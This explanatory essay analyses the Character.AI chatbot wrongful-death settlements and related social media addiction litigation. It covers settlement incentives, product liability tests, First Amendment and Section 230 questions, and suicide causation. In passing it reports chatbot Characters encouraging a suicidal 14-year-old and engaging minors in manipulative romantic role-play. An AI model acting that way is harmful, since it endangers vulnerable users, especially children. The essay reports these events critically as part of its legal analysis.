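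Clay Calvert writes on media and technology law for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. In an article of 17 February, he wrote that the suits raise questions that "settlements won't resolve", including whether chatbots are products and whether they caused a particular suicide, which usually has many causes. He did not say why the companies had settled. Calvert has argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, which would defeat most of these claims, so he has a reason to deny that a payment vindicates them. However, his point about settlements does not depend on his First Amendment argument.

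A settlement reveals little about the merits of a claim, as some invented figures show. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 million at trial, and that the trial will cost it $5 million win or lose. Going to trial then costs it $15 million on average, so it saves money by settling for anything less, even though it expects to win. If it also expects a trial to reveal embarrassing documents that would cost it $10 million in lost business, it will pay up to $25 million to settle the same weak claim. A company with no such documents but a 60 per cent chance of losing, by its own estimate, will pay up to $65 million. An outsider who knows only that a company settled cannot tell these cases apart. Knowing the amount would help, but it is secret in the Character.AI cases.

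The settlement suggests that the defendants saw a real risk. Defendants do not usually offer much for a claim they consider hopeless, and these defendants settled with every family at once after a judge had refused to dismiss the main claims. The settlement does not show whether they feared the law, the jury or the publicity.

Risk avoidance is compatible with accountability, because fear of an expensive lawsuit is one of the main ways liability law changes what companies do. In the example above, a company that expects to pay $15 million each time a family sues has a strong reason to fix its product, whatever its lawyers think of the claims. Commentators who stress accountability and those who stress risk avoidance may therefore agree about what happened in January. They differ on whether a payment without a finding of fault counts as accountability.

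Miller's contrast with social media no longer held by the end of the month. Snap settled the same social media case, and TikTok followed just before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube to face the claims, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026). Google had settled over Character.AI in the same month that it was still prepared to defend YouTube, which suggests that the choice to settle depended more on the particular case than on any difference between the chatbot and social media industries. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta also settled with a teenage plaintiff in October, in the middle of another trial.

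These later deals make the Character.AI settlement look more ordinary, but it isn't trivial. Technology companies may be settling with teenagers more often because they now expect juries to side with the teenagers.

### What would decide between these views

A Character.AI trial might have produced child protections as well as a legal rule, as a dispute over Meta suggests. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected in August 2026 that the settlement omitted protections his state had already won at trial. Torrez was defending his own result, and a state can ask for things that a family cannot. But Garcia had also asked for an order changing the product, and nobody outside the deal knows whether she gave that up for money.

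Experts disagree about whether the families' claims were legally sound, and so about whether the companies escaped a judgment or paid to end suits they would have won. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh cited *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticizes teenage suicide. He did not think a jury should decide whether such a portrayal was unreasonable, given how few people in any audience act on it. Bergman found it "repugnant" to suggest that a child has a constitutional right to be groomed by a machine. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, made the narrower point that the Constitution does not protect everything that counts as speech. Even a ruling that chatbots produce speech might therefore not have ended the families' claims.

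Only what OpenAI and Meta did after January can show whether the settlement put pressure on them. Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025, two months before the settlement, so it cannot have prompted them. Calvert also listed several other reasons to expect more litigation, including law firms that advertise for clients harmed by chatbots and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots that began in September 2025. If OpenAI changed its product or settled a case in 2026, any of these could have been the cause.

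The settlement would also put less pressure on other chatbot companies if Character.AI was an unusual defendant, and in some ways it was. Teenagers made up a huge part of its audience, according to Wilkins, and it had a far richer co-defendant. Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI was struggling to earn revenue by the time it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A company in that position might have reasons to settle that OpenAI does not.

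The lack of a ruling matters less if legislators write the rules. Fairplay wanted Congress to act "rather than wait for the courts", and California had already acted. State Senator Steve Padilla worked with Garcia on a bill, signed in October 2025, that lets families sue chatbot operators who fail to ensure that their products are safe. He told the Washington Post that none of it would have been possible without her. Families could sue under that law whether or not courts eventually decide that a chatbot is a product.

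## What avoiding a trial and verdict changed

A trial verdict in Garcia's case would not have bound other courts, because only an appeal court can set a rule that other judges must follow. The settlement removed the chance of both a verdict and an appeal ruling, which could have helped later families in different ways.

### Verdicts, orders and appeals

A jury's verdict binds the parties to the case. Jurors usually answer short questions on a form, such as whether the company was negligent and whether its negligence caused the harm. They don't explain their answers, so other judges have no reasoning to follow. Some courts let a later plaintiff hold a defendant to an earlier jury's finding against it, but Florida generally requires both sides to have taken part in the first case. For everyone else, a verdict is mainly information about how one jury judged the evidence and how much it awarded.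 Lawyers use that figure when they negotiate similar claims.

A trial judge's written order contains reasons, but it is only persuasive authority. Other judges, including those in Judge Conway's own district, may adopt its reasoning, reject it or ignore it.

An Eleventh Circuit decision would have bound federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but judges in Texas, Colorado and New York, where the other families sued, could have treated it only as persuasive. A ruling on whether a Character's messages are speech would have governed later federal cases in all three Eleventh Circuit states, because the First Amendment is federal law. The Florida Supreme Court has the final say on whether an app is a product under Florida law. A federal appeals court can predict that court's answer or ask for it, but Florida's state judges need not accept the prediction.

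### What remains of Garcia's case

Because the case settled, Judge Conway never ruled on a full factual record. A judge can normally do so at summary judgment, after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, when one of them argues that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Character Technologies could have raised its speech defence again then, using evidence about how its engineers trained the model. Google could have used Shazeer's sworn account to dispute its role in building the model. No jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death or set damages for his parents' loss.

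The settlement also meant that no witness from Character Technologies or Google had to explain the companies' internal documents to a jury under cross-examination. Garcia's lawyers had some of these documents, and a few became public through her Senate testimony. The next family to sue Google over the app will have to ask for the same material again. Bergman's firm already knows roughly what exists, but courts commonly restrict how lawyers may use confidential documents outside the case in which they obtained them.

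The complaint survives the settlement, and the May 2025 order very probably does too. A settlement does not erase a judge's earlier rulings, so parties who want one withdrawn have to ask. In *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the Supreme Court held that settling during an appeal does not ordinarily entitle the losing side to have the lower court's judgment erased, though trial judges have more freedom with their own orders. JURIST and Legal Newsline both reported Judge Conway's dismissal of the case in January, but neither mentioned a request to withdraw the order or directly addressed whether it still stands.

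Because of the settlement, nobody can now appeal Judge Conway's order. When the companies were asking for an immediate appeal in 2025, FIRE warned that the ruling might otherwise sit "untouched, potentially for years". The order remains as tentative as it was when she wrote it, and it rests on unproven allegations.

The lack of an Eleventh Circuit ruling has an advantage for later plaintiffs. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress had argued that the court's guidance was crucial because no national precedent existed on the constitutional status of AI-generated content. They expected that guidance to favour the industry, and it might have. A reversal on the speech question could have badly damaged similar suits in the circuit's three states. A family suing another chatbot company can now cite an early decision in a plaintiff's favour, and the defendant can answer that the decision is provisional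 but not that a higher court rejected it.

### The case against settling, and the reply

*Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) makes the best-known objection to settlement, which is that it leaves out the public. Fiss, a Yale law professor, was answering a movement that wanted to steer American lawsuits towards negotiation. Its supporters, he wrote, pictured a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours who ask a stranger to decide it. On that view, a settlement achieves the same thing as a judgment at less expense. Fiss argued that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the law and make it effective, and that they cannot go looking for cases. When the parties settle, they may have made peace "while leaving justice undone", and the judge loses the chance to interpret the law.

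That part of his argument fits Garcia's case closely, because Judge Conway never got back to the questions she had postponed.

Fiss also thought that settlements reflect the parties' wealth. A poor plaintiff may know less about the likely result, need the money sooner and be unable to pay for a long case. Garcia faced one of the world's richest companies, though she had a specialist law firm and two campaigning organisations on her side. Fiss doubted that paying lawyers a share of the winnings solves this problem, since it leaves the plaintiff dependent on lawyers who want "a hefty slice" of the recovery. The Florida settlement led to a dispute over such a share. In February 2026, Law360 reported, an Orlando firm asked the court for part of the pending settlement and complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and a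 judge ordered it to produce documents to support them.

Another objection, which Fiss raised about class actions, is that a judge deciding whether to approve a settlement ends up comparing it with a judgment the judge can only imagine. The courts that reviewed the children's settlements with Character.AI had a similar difficulty, because no chatbot death case had reached a verdict when the families agreed terms in January 2026.

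He also worried about enforcement. A judge who has heard the evidence knows what danger an order was meant to prevent and can tell whether the defendant is still causing it, while a judge enforcing a settlement has to reconstruct the danger afterwards. Garcia had asked for an order changing how the app worked. Even if the confidential terms include promises to make such changes, no judge has made findings that would help to interpret them.

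Fiss objected to what the public loses when cases settle, but he did not want courts to force anyone to litigate, which he said would interfere with the parties' autonomy. On his view, Garcia was entitled to settle, even though the public lost something when she did.

Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York who had spent decades on mass injury cases, pointed out in his reply, *Comments on Owen M. Fiss, Against Settlement (1984)* (Weinstein, 2009), that the courts could not possibly try every case. In the year to September 2008, litigants filed 267,257 civil suits in the federal courts, which held 2,175 civil trials. Long cases also put unnecessary stress on families. He thought settlement was essential for the Vietnam veterans who blamed their illnesses on the herbicide Agent Orange, because they would probably have lost in court for lack of scientific proof. The settlement gave them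 ten years of insurance against diseases the herbicide might have caused, and paid for social work agencies in all fifty states.

The Character.AI families had some of the same reasons to settle. Causation was their hardest problem too, and a settlement removed the risk of losing on it. It also spared them from hearing lawyers argue in open court over their children's messages and medical histories, though this mattered less to Garcia, whose complaint had already published many painful details. Payment should also come sooner than after a trial and appeal. The timing was important because Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré reported. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most suits against a company, so a family still waiting for trial would have had to pursue Google alone or wait with the other creditors to be paid.

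Other families can still seek the ruling that these families gave up. That fairly answers anyone who blames Garcia for settling, but it is less effective against Fiss's objection to settlement, because the next plaintiff will face the same pressures and may receive the same kind of offer.

Weinstein conceded to Fiss that mass settlements hold back the development of the law, and he thought courts should encourage full litigation where a settlement would hide critical facts from the public. For most large groups of cases, he preferred to try a few and settle the rest. He had tried about seventy asbestos cases arising from work at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, and lawyers used the verdicts to value and settle many thousands more. Early decisions can also hurt plaintiffs. In the breast implant litigation, judges in New York and Oregon cut off broad claims that lacked scientific support. Weinstein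 thought more trials might have saved some manufacturers from unnecessary bankruptcy.

### The Los Angeles trial

The suits accusing social media companies of addicting children have followed Weinstein's pattern. California brought the state-court cases together in a coordinated proceeding before Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court. The first to reach a jury was a bellwether, a case tried to show how others in a large group might go. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., testified that she had started using social media as early as age six. After Snap and TikTok settled with her, Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube went to trial.

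The trial lasted almost seven weeks, according to the Daily Journal, and the jury reached its verdict on 25 March, the ninth day of deliberations. Jurors found both companies negligent and blamed them for the woman's depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). They awarded her $3 million in compensation and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent of it. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, so they heard further evidence on punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. They then added $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

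Meta and YouTube asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers argued that the plaintiff had "directly targeted speech" by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). They also said there was too little evidence that YouTube believed it was harming young people and continued anyway.

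Kuhl refused Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June. According to Sunil's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), she responded to the companies' Section 230 defence by holding that the statute does not cover a company's own design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Meta said it expected to win on appeal. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

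### What later plaintiffs gained

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta and Google, but the verdict gives lawyers on both sides of similar cases a figure to adjust up or down. Sunil counted more than 3,300 such suits in the California state courts and about 2,400 in federal court. If every state plaintiff won the same amount, the total would be almost $20 billion. That will not happen, because many plaintiffs have weaker evidence or milder injuries and some will lose. Still, an AFP report, in The Standard's *US jury finds Meta, YouTube liable in social media addiction trial* (2026), said the verdict gave other plaintiffs "significant leverage". The Character.AI settlement gives lawyers for other families no such figure, because they don't know what the defendants paid.

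The trial also showed that a jury would accept the plaintiff's argument on causation and hold the defendants responsible for a young woman's depression, even though they could try to blame it on other things in her life. Lawyers on both sides saw which evidence worked and what the defence would need to prepare for in later cases.

Other courts may find Kuhl's reasoning on Section 230 persuasive but don't have to follow it. She oversees the other coordinated cases, though, so their lawyers can expect her to take the same view. The appeal could matter more, because a published decision by the California Court of Appeal binds every trial court in the state. Such a decision could also overturn the verdict and undermine thousands of claims, a risk the Character.AI plaintiffs avoided.

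Meta settled its next large case on 26 August, while the trial was under way. A federal judge in California had mostly refused to decide the states' claims without a trial and had scheduled one for August with an advisory jury, whose findings the judge may reject, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reports that the deal resolved the claims of 47 states, 29 of which had first sued in 2023, and that Meta agreed to add child-safety measures. Headlines put the settlement at between $17 billion and $18 billion. The states' own figure was "up to $17.1 billion", according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*.

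The New Mexico verdict was a closer guide to that sum than the Los Angeles verdict, since a state had brought the New Mexico case too. Meta had lost in Los Angeles in March, and the same month a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for breaking state law. The two defeats must have made a third trial look more dangerous. But the states accused Meta of misleading the public and collecting young children's data. Their claims did not depend on proving what had made one woman depressed, so K.G.M.'s award in Los Angeles could not be used to estimate what those claims were worth.

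The August deal also cut short a trial, so Fiss's objection applies to it as well. But the public learned more from it than from the Character.AI settlement, because the settlement amount is known and the states could say what Meta had promised to change. Meta (2026) used its announcement to call on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, much as Character.AI had promised in January to encourage its competitors to follow its example.

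### Where the comparison fails

Bellwether trials are useful because thousands of similar cases are pending. The Character.AI settlement included only five known suits, and even if the "numerous claimants" in the later filings included other families, the total was probably far below the thousands. A verdict for Garcia would have helped families suing other chatbot companies. But those companies' products and safety measures differ from Character.AI's, so the families would have had more trouble using her award to estimate what their claims were worth than one Instagram user has using another Instagram user's award.

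Garcia's case might have resolved whether a chatbot app is a product, because her strict liability claims depended on that question. The Los Angeles verdict in K.G.M.'s case could not resolve it for Instagram, because that verdict was for negligence, which applies whether or not the app is a product.

Kuhl could also tell her jury to ignore content because K.G.M. blamed features such as automatic scrolling, which work the same way whatever a user is watching. A jury could, to some extent, have judged Character.AI's missing age checks without considering content, but it could hardly have judged Garcia's complaint about a Character's romantic and humanlike manner without considering what the Character said. Kuhl's instruction was one of her main reasons for upholding the verdict, and a judge in a chatbot case may not be able to give the same one.

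K.G.M. told the jury how she had used the apps and how they had affected her. Garcia's lawyers would have had to prove why her 14-year-old son killed himself, and he could not testify. That case would have been harder to win, and the $6 million K.G.M. was awarded for depression and anxiety is a poor guide to what a jury would have awarded for a child's death if they had won.

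## Whether a chatbot is a product and its output protected speech

The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent did not decide a product liability claim because Judge Kuhl had ruled such claims out more than two years earlier. In *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2023), she held that platforms such as Instagram are not products under product liability law, but she let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. Judge Conway ruled differently on Character.AI in May 2025.

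For a family suing a chatbot company, whether the chatbot is a product matters less than whether its messages are protected speech. If a court decides that the chatbot is not a product, the family loses its strict liability claims and has to prove that the company was negligent. If the court decides that the messages are protected speech, the family may lose its negligence claims as well.

### Software, services and things

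In April, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) wrote for Law.com that the prevailing theory was still that software is not a product. One reason is that strict liability developed around mass-produced objects that buyers take home and cannot easily inspect. Services, such as a doctor's advice, differ from one customer to the next, and providers are judged on whether they took reasonable care. A chatbot resembles a service because it runs on the company's computers and writes a new reply for each user, but it also resembles a manufactured good because the company supplies one model to millions of people and no professional exercises judgement over any particular reply.

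*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a complaint against OpenAI that relies on the company's own description of ChatGPT as a product. That description does little to settle whether the law treats ChatGPT as one, since companies also use the word for things like mortgages.

An older case about a book, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is more helpful. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. The court added that software might also be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to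 do. A chatbot can both express ideas and serve as a technical tool in the same conversation.

Some judges avoid classifying the whole program. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, rejected an all-or-nothing approach and asked whether each allegedly defective feature worked like a physical object or was more like an idea. Parental controls and age checks easily qualified as product features, since makers of physical goods also fit child locks. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as extending this reasoning to a chatbot. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, instead reads it as treating an entire chatbot as a product. The guide is closer to what Judge Conway wrote, because her ruling covered only some of the allegations.

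The feature-by-feature approach is hardest to apply to the model itself, as Christian Dobson Santiago explains in a student law review article, *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026). A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but when a system holds a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the defect "consists in what it says to him".

Google made a related argument in May 2026, when it asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. Google said that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The variation in replies supports this argument less than it seems to, because they all come from the same trained model. If the training makes that model likely to play along with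 a suicidal user, every copy has the same tendency.

### Two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff who shows that a chatbot is a product must still prove that it is defective. California lets a plaintiff use either of two tests, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide they blame on ChatGPT, invoke this test in their lawsuit against OpenAI.

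Under the **risk-benefit test**, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater. Florida's Supreme Court favours the consumer expectations test. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), it declined to make every plaintiff prove that a safer design existed, though a plaintiff may offer one as evidence.

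The tests can be tried on one feature: a companion chatbot that continues a romantic role-play after the user mentions self-harm.

What consumers expect from a chatbot depends on who they are. An adult who has set up a tragic love story may want the chatbot to stay in character. A parent who sees an app rated for twelve-year-olds would expect the role-play to stop when a child writes about hurting himself, and most jurors could say so from their own experience. The company would cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products that ordinary users know well enough to have definite expectations about their safety. It would argue that few people know how a language model handles a hint of self-harm. The family would answer that nobody needs to understand the model to expect it to stop the role-play.

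That answer is more persuasive when the child writes plainly. In Sewell's last exchange, he asked the Daenerys Character what it would think if he could "come home right now", and it encouraged him to. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) and Rinkerman both reproduce the messages. Neither message mentions death, so a keyword filter would have let both through. A safer design would have had to use his earlier messages as context.

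Under the risk-benefit test, the family would propose such a design, with software that monitors the whole conversation, ends the role-play when it detects danger, and gives the user a way to reach a person. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of 100,000 weekly users have suicidal thoughts, the proportion OpenAI disclosed for ChatGPT, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would reach 135 people in danger, miss 15, and interrupt about 1,000 harmless conversations, so about seven of every eight interruptions would be mistakes. A jury would have to weigh those mistakes against the lives the detector might save. Because a mistaken interruption only spoils a scene, the design would look reasonable to most juries even with a poor detector.

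The company could still argue that users would lose something, because some people may tell a fictional character things they would tell nobody else, and a sudden switch to a helpline notice might drive them away. A notice is also not always enough. Calvert reports that OpenAI's answer to the Raines is that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. If so, the safety feature was clearly feasible, but the family would have to identify a further change, such as ending the conversation, that would have worked better.

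### McGinnis's objection

John McGinnis doubts that courts can do this weighing. JURIST quotes him as writing that strict liability for AI reflects "epistemological arrogance". His worry about unseen benefits applies readily to companion chatbots, since a court hears about a child who died but not about users who felt less alone because of the same app.

The usual defence of strict liability comes from Justice Roger Traynor's concurrence in a 1944 California Supreme Court case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, Traynor argued that makers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and that they can insure against injuries that would ruin a family and treat the premium as a cost of doing business. The point about foresight applies strongly to chatbots, because the company can study millions of conversations while a parent usually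 sees none of them.

McGinnis's objection is stronger against the consumer-expectations test, which leaves out benefits, than against the risk-benefit test, which requires the jury to consider them. Its strength also depends on the remedy. Character.AI could have added age checks without depriving adults of whatever good its Characters did them. But a rule that made the company pay whenever a distressed user came to harm might well have led it to stop serving distressed users.

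### The argument for protecting the output

Calvert thinks the First Amendment may be the ultimate issue, but he says families might still win if they could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement.

That test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Speech loses protection as incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. A suicide case would almost never qualify, because a language model has no intention in the ordinary sense and nobody at the company intended the particular message. Suicide is also generally not a crime. Minnesota's Supreme Court relied on that fact in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) to hold that encouraging suicide was not incitement, and it struck down the part of a state law that prohibited such encouragement.

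The argument that chatbot output is speech starts from the fact that it consists of words. An article from AEI, the think tank for which Calvert writes, argues that *Garcia* "boils down to whether a chatbot's speech" caused harm, however the family's lawyers framed it. It relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games. Volokh adds that emotional manipulation does not set chatbots apart, because "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative", as he told Bloomberg Government.

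Others worry more about governments than about juries. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the same outlet that if the output were unprotected, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. A jury awarding damages for a child's death is quite different from a legislature dictating an opinion, but the Supreme Court has treated damages awards as government restrictions on speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Companies also react to both laws and damages awards. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* predicts that developers facing broad liability would restrict what their models say, starting with some of the information users find most useful.

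The legal argument for protecting chatbot output does not depend on sympathy for the companies. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Yiyang Mei (2026) argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and regards this as a reason to rebuild the doctrine.

The defendants' best argument may be one that focuses on the user rather than the model. Dobson Santiago argues that courts have been wrong to ask whether the machine is a speaker, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request delivery of foreign communist propaganda. Justice Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the addressees had constitutional rights of their own, even if the foreign governments sending the material might have had none. A user who reads and thinks about a chatbot's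 reply is in a similar position. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson defended First Amendment protection for AI output partly on this ground in a 2023 article, which also relied on users' right to speak with the help of AI.

Dobson Santiago acknowledges a danger in his own argument. If every rule that affected a chatbot's words had to meet strict constitutional standards, he writes, Sewell's mother and every plaintiff after her would lose. He would therefore protect expression and leave functional design to ordinary law, though he concedes that the two are hardest to separate in the cases that matter most.

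### Replies from the families' side

Mary Anne Franks argues that even speech can fall outside the Constitution's protection. She told Bloomberg Government that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. She also blames three decades of litigation over Section 230 for a habit of treating everything that happens online as speech.

Case law supports her example about suicide, but courts disagree about it. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide, and rejected her free speech defence. The Minnesota decision protected encouraging suicide as speech but upheld a ban on assisting it. Carter also knew whom she was talking to and what he was about to do, and it's hard to attribute that knowledge to a company whose software wrote the message.

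Other exceptions fit these cases unevenly. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity, none of which describes a chatbot that plays along with a child's despair. Sexual role-play with a minor is different, because the Supreme Court has let states keep sexual material from children since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), even when adults have a right to it. The First Amendment may therefore have been less of an obstacle for the families whose complaints centred on sexual messages than for the families whose children died.

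Matthew Bergman makes the bolder argument that chatbot output isn't anyone's speech. He described it to Bloomberg Government as "purely a process of statistical correlation", in which a company sets some rough parameters and the chatbot is then "on its own". Legal scholars make a more careful version of the argument. Hilbert describes a requirement that Austin and Levy call "speech certainty", under which people speak only if they know what they have said when they say it. A programmer knows what a conventional program will print, but an engineer who trains a language model does not know what it will tell a particular user and will never see most of its replies.

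Bergman's argument is hard to reconcile with his clients' claims, which blame the company for how the chatbot behaved. If the chatbot acts on its own, the company looks less responsible for what it does. Hilbert argues that people shape the output at every stage, by choosing what the model optimises for, which data it learns from, who may use it and what safeguards surround it. That helps a plaintiff prove fault, but a defendant could use the same facts to show that the output is human speech.

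The families can escape the difficulty by distinguishing an intention to make Characters behave a certain way from an intention to convey a message. The traditional test for whether conduct counts as expression requires an intention to convey a particular message, and a company can intend its Characters to be affectionate and hard to leave without intending to say anything. Choices about engagement could therefore create liability without being speech, while a decision to train a model to oppose racism, for example, might well be expressive. The families would still have to answer the argument based on listeners' rights, because the right to read in Lamont did not depend on what the sender intended.

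### Section 230

Section 230 protects an online service only against claims over information that someone else provided. It defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A forum that hosts a cruel post is protected because a user wrote it. When a chatbot writes the cruel message, the only other person in the conversation is usually the victim, so there is usually no other user to treat as the author.

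A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Section 230 protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, but noted that no court had settled the matter. Bloomberg Government reported the same month that no defendant in the chatbot cases had yet invoked Section 230.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* explains why it is a weak defense for a company to argue that its model merely rearranges what other people wrote in the training data. If a false statement existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it, it cannot have come from anyone else. Volokh has also observed that people speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and they can still be liable for libel.

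The user's part in the conversation gives the company a better argument. Reason reports Goldman's suggestion that the law might come to treat the model and the person prompting it as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. Jess Miers, another scholar of internet law, finds it hard to justify liability when a company has installed reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. Character.AI could also have argued that users wrote the descriptions of many Characters. But the definition includes the words "in part", so it is hard for a company to escape by showing that users helped, and Garcia alleged that users contributed less than the company.

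A company that tells a court its chatbot's messages are its own protected expression has practically conceded that they are not information from another provider. It can avoid that concession by relying on its users' right to listen, which may be one reason that argument has become popular.

### Proving what caused a death

All the death claims require proof that the defect was a factual cause, meaning that it contributed substantially to the death. It need not be the only cause. Many things influence a suicide, as Calvert points out, but that defeats a claim only if the app's contribution was trivial or the death would have happened anyway.

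The plaintiff must also prove legal cause, which has traditionally been especially difficult in cases of suicide. Courts regarded suicide as the person's own deliberate act, an intervening cause that broke the causal link between anyone else's earlier carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, or had caused a mental condition in which he could not understand what he was doing or could not resist the impulse. A California appeal court applied the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), and treated a person who could still control himself differently.

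Newer decisions give more weight to foreseeability. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), Florida's Supreme Court let a family sue a doctor over the suicide of a patient who was not in custody, and left a jury to decide whether the death was a foreseeable result of poor treatment. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, if a defendant was careless because of the danger that someone would act in a certain way, that person's act does not excuse the defendant. This helps families who accuse a company of failing to protect suicidal users, because they can argue that suicide was the very risk at issue. The law also expects less self-control from a 14-year-old than from an adult, which helps the families of children.

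Whatever rule applies, the plaintiff has to prove that the defect caused the harm, not just that the app did. In the role-play example, the family would have to show that earlier messages revealed the danger, that a feasible system would have recognised it and stopped the role-play, and that the child would probably then have lived. Chat logs are unusually good evidence for most of this because they record what the child wrote and read, and when. They can't show what he would have done after an interruption, so a jury would have to infer that from the testimony of expert witnesses and people who knew him.

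The final step of a failure-to-warn claim is easier to prove, because a parent can testify about what she would have done if she had been warned. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI, and that causation and proof remain central.

### Rulings in 2026

Several judges ruled on closely related questions after the Character.AI settlement, in cases about social media, advertising and defamation. It is unclear whether any of them cited *Garcia*, and none had to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

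When Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June, she addressed the First Amendment as well as Section 230. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, she separated liability for content from liability for product design, and on that basis distinguished *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court moderation case Meta had relied on. Families suing chatbot companies will quote this ruling, even though their claims are harder to separate from content.

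The Section 230 decision closest to generative AI is *Bouck v. Meta*, of 24 March. A federal court in northern California considered Meta's use of generative AI to enhance or revise advertisements, as it had in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024). Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* explains that in both cases the court distinguished publishing material from contributing enough to it to lose Section 230's protection, and treated how much Meta contributed as a question of fact. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that *Bouck* was decided at the motion-to-dismiss stage and binds no other court, and that the Ninth Circuit may never approve it. Still, a chatbot's maker contributes far more to a reply than Meta does to an advertiser's picture, so the reasoning should apply more strongly to the chatbot's maker.

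Massachusetts's highest court ruled against Meta in a suit by the state. Goldman, who defends Section 230, complained in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) that the opinion severely limits the statute in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it there. By July, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson saw a broader trend. The firm's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises their view that courts are growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss.

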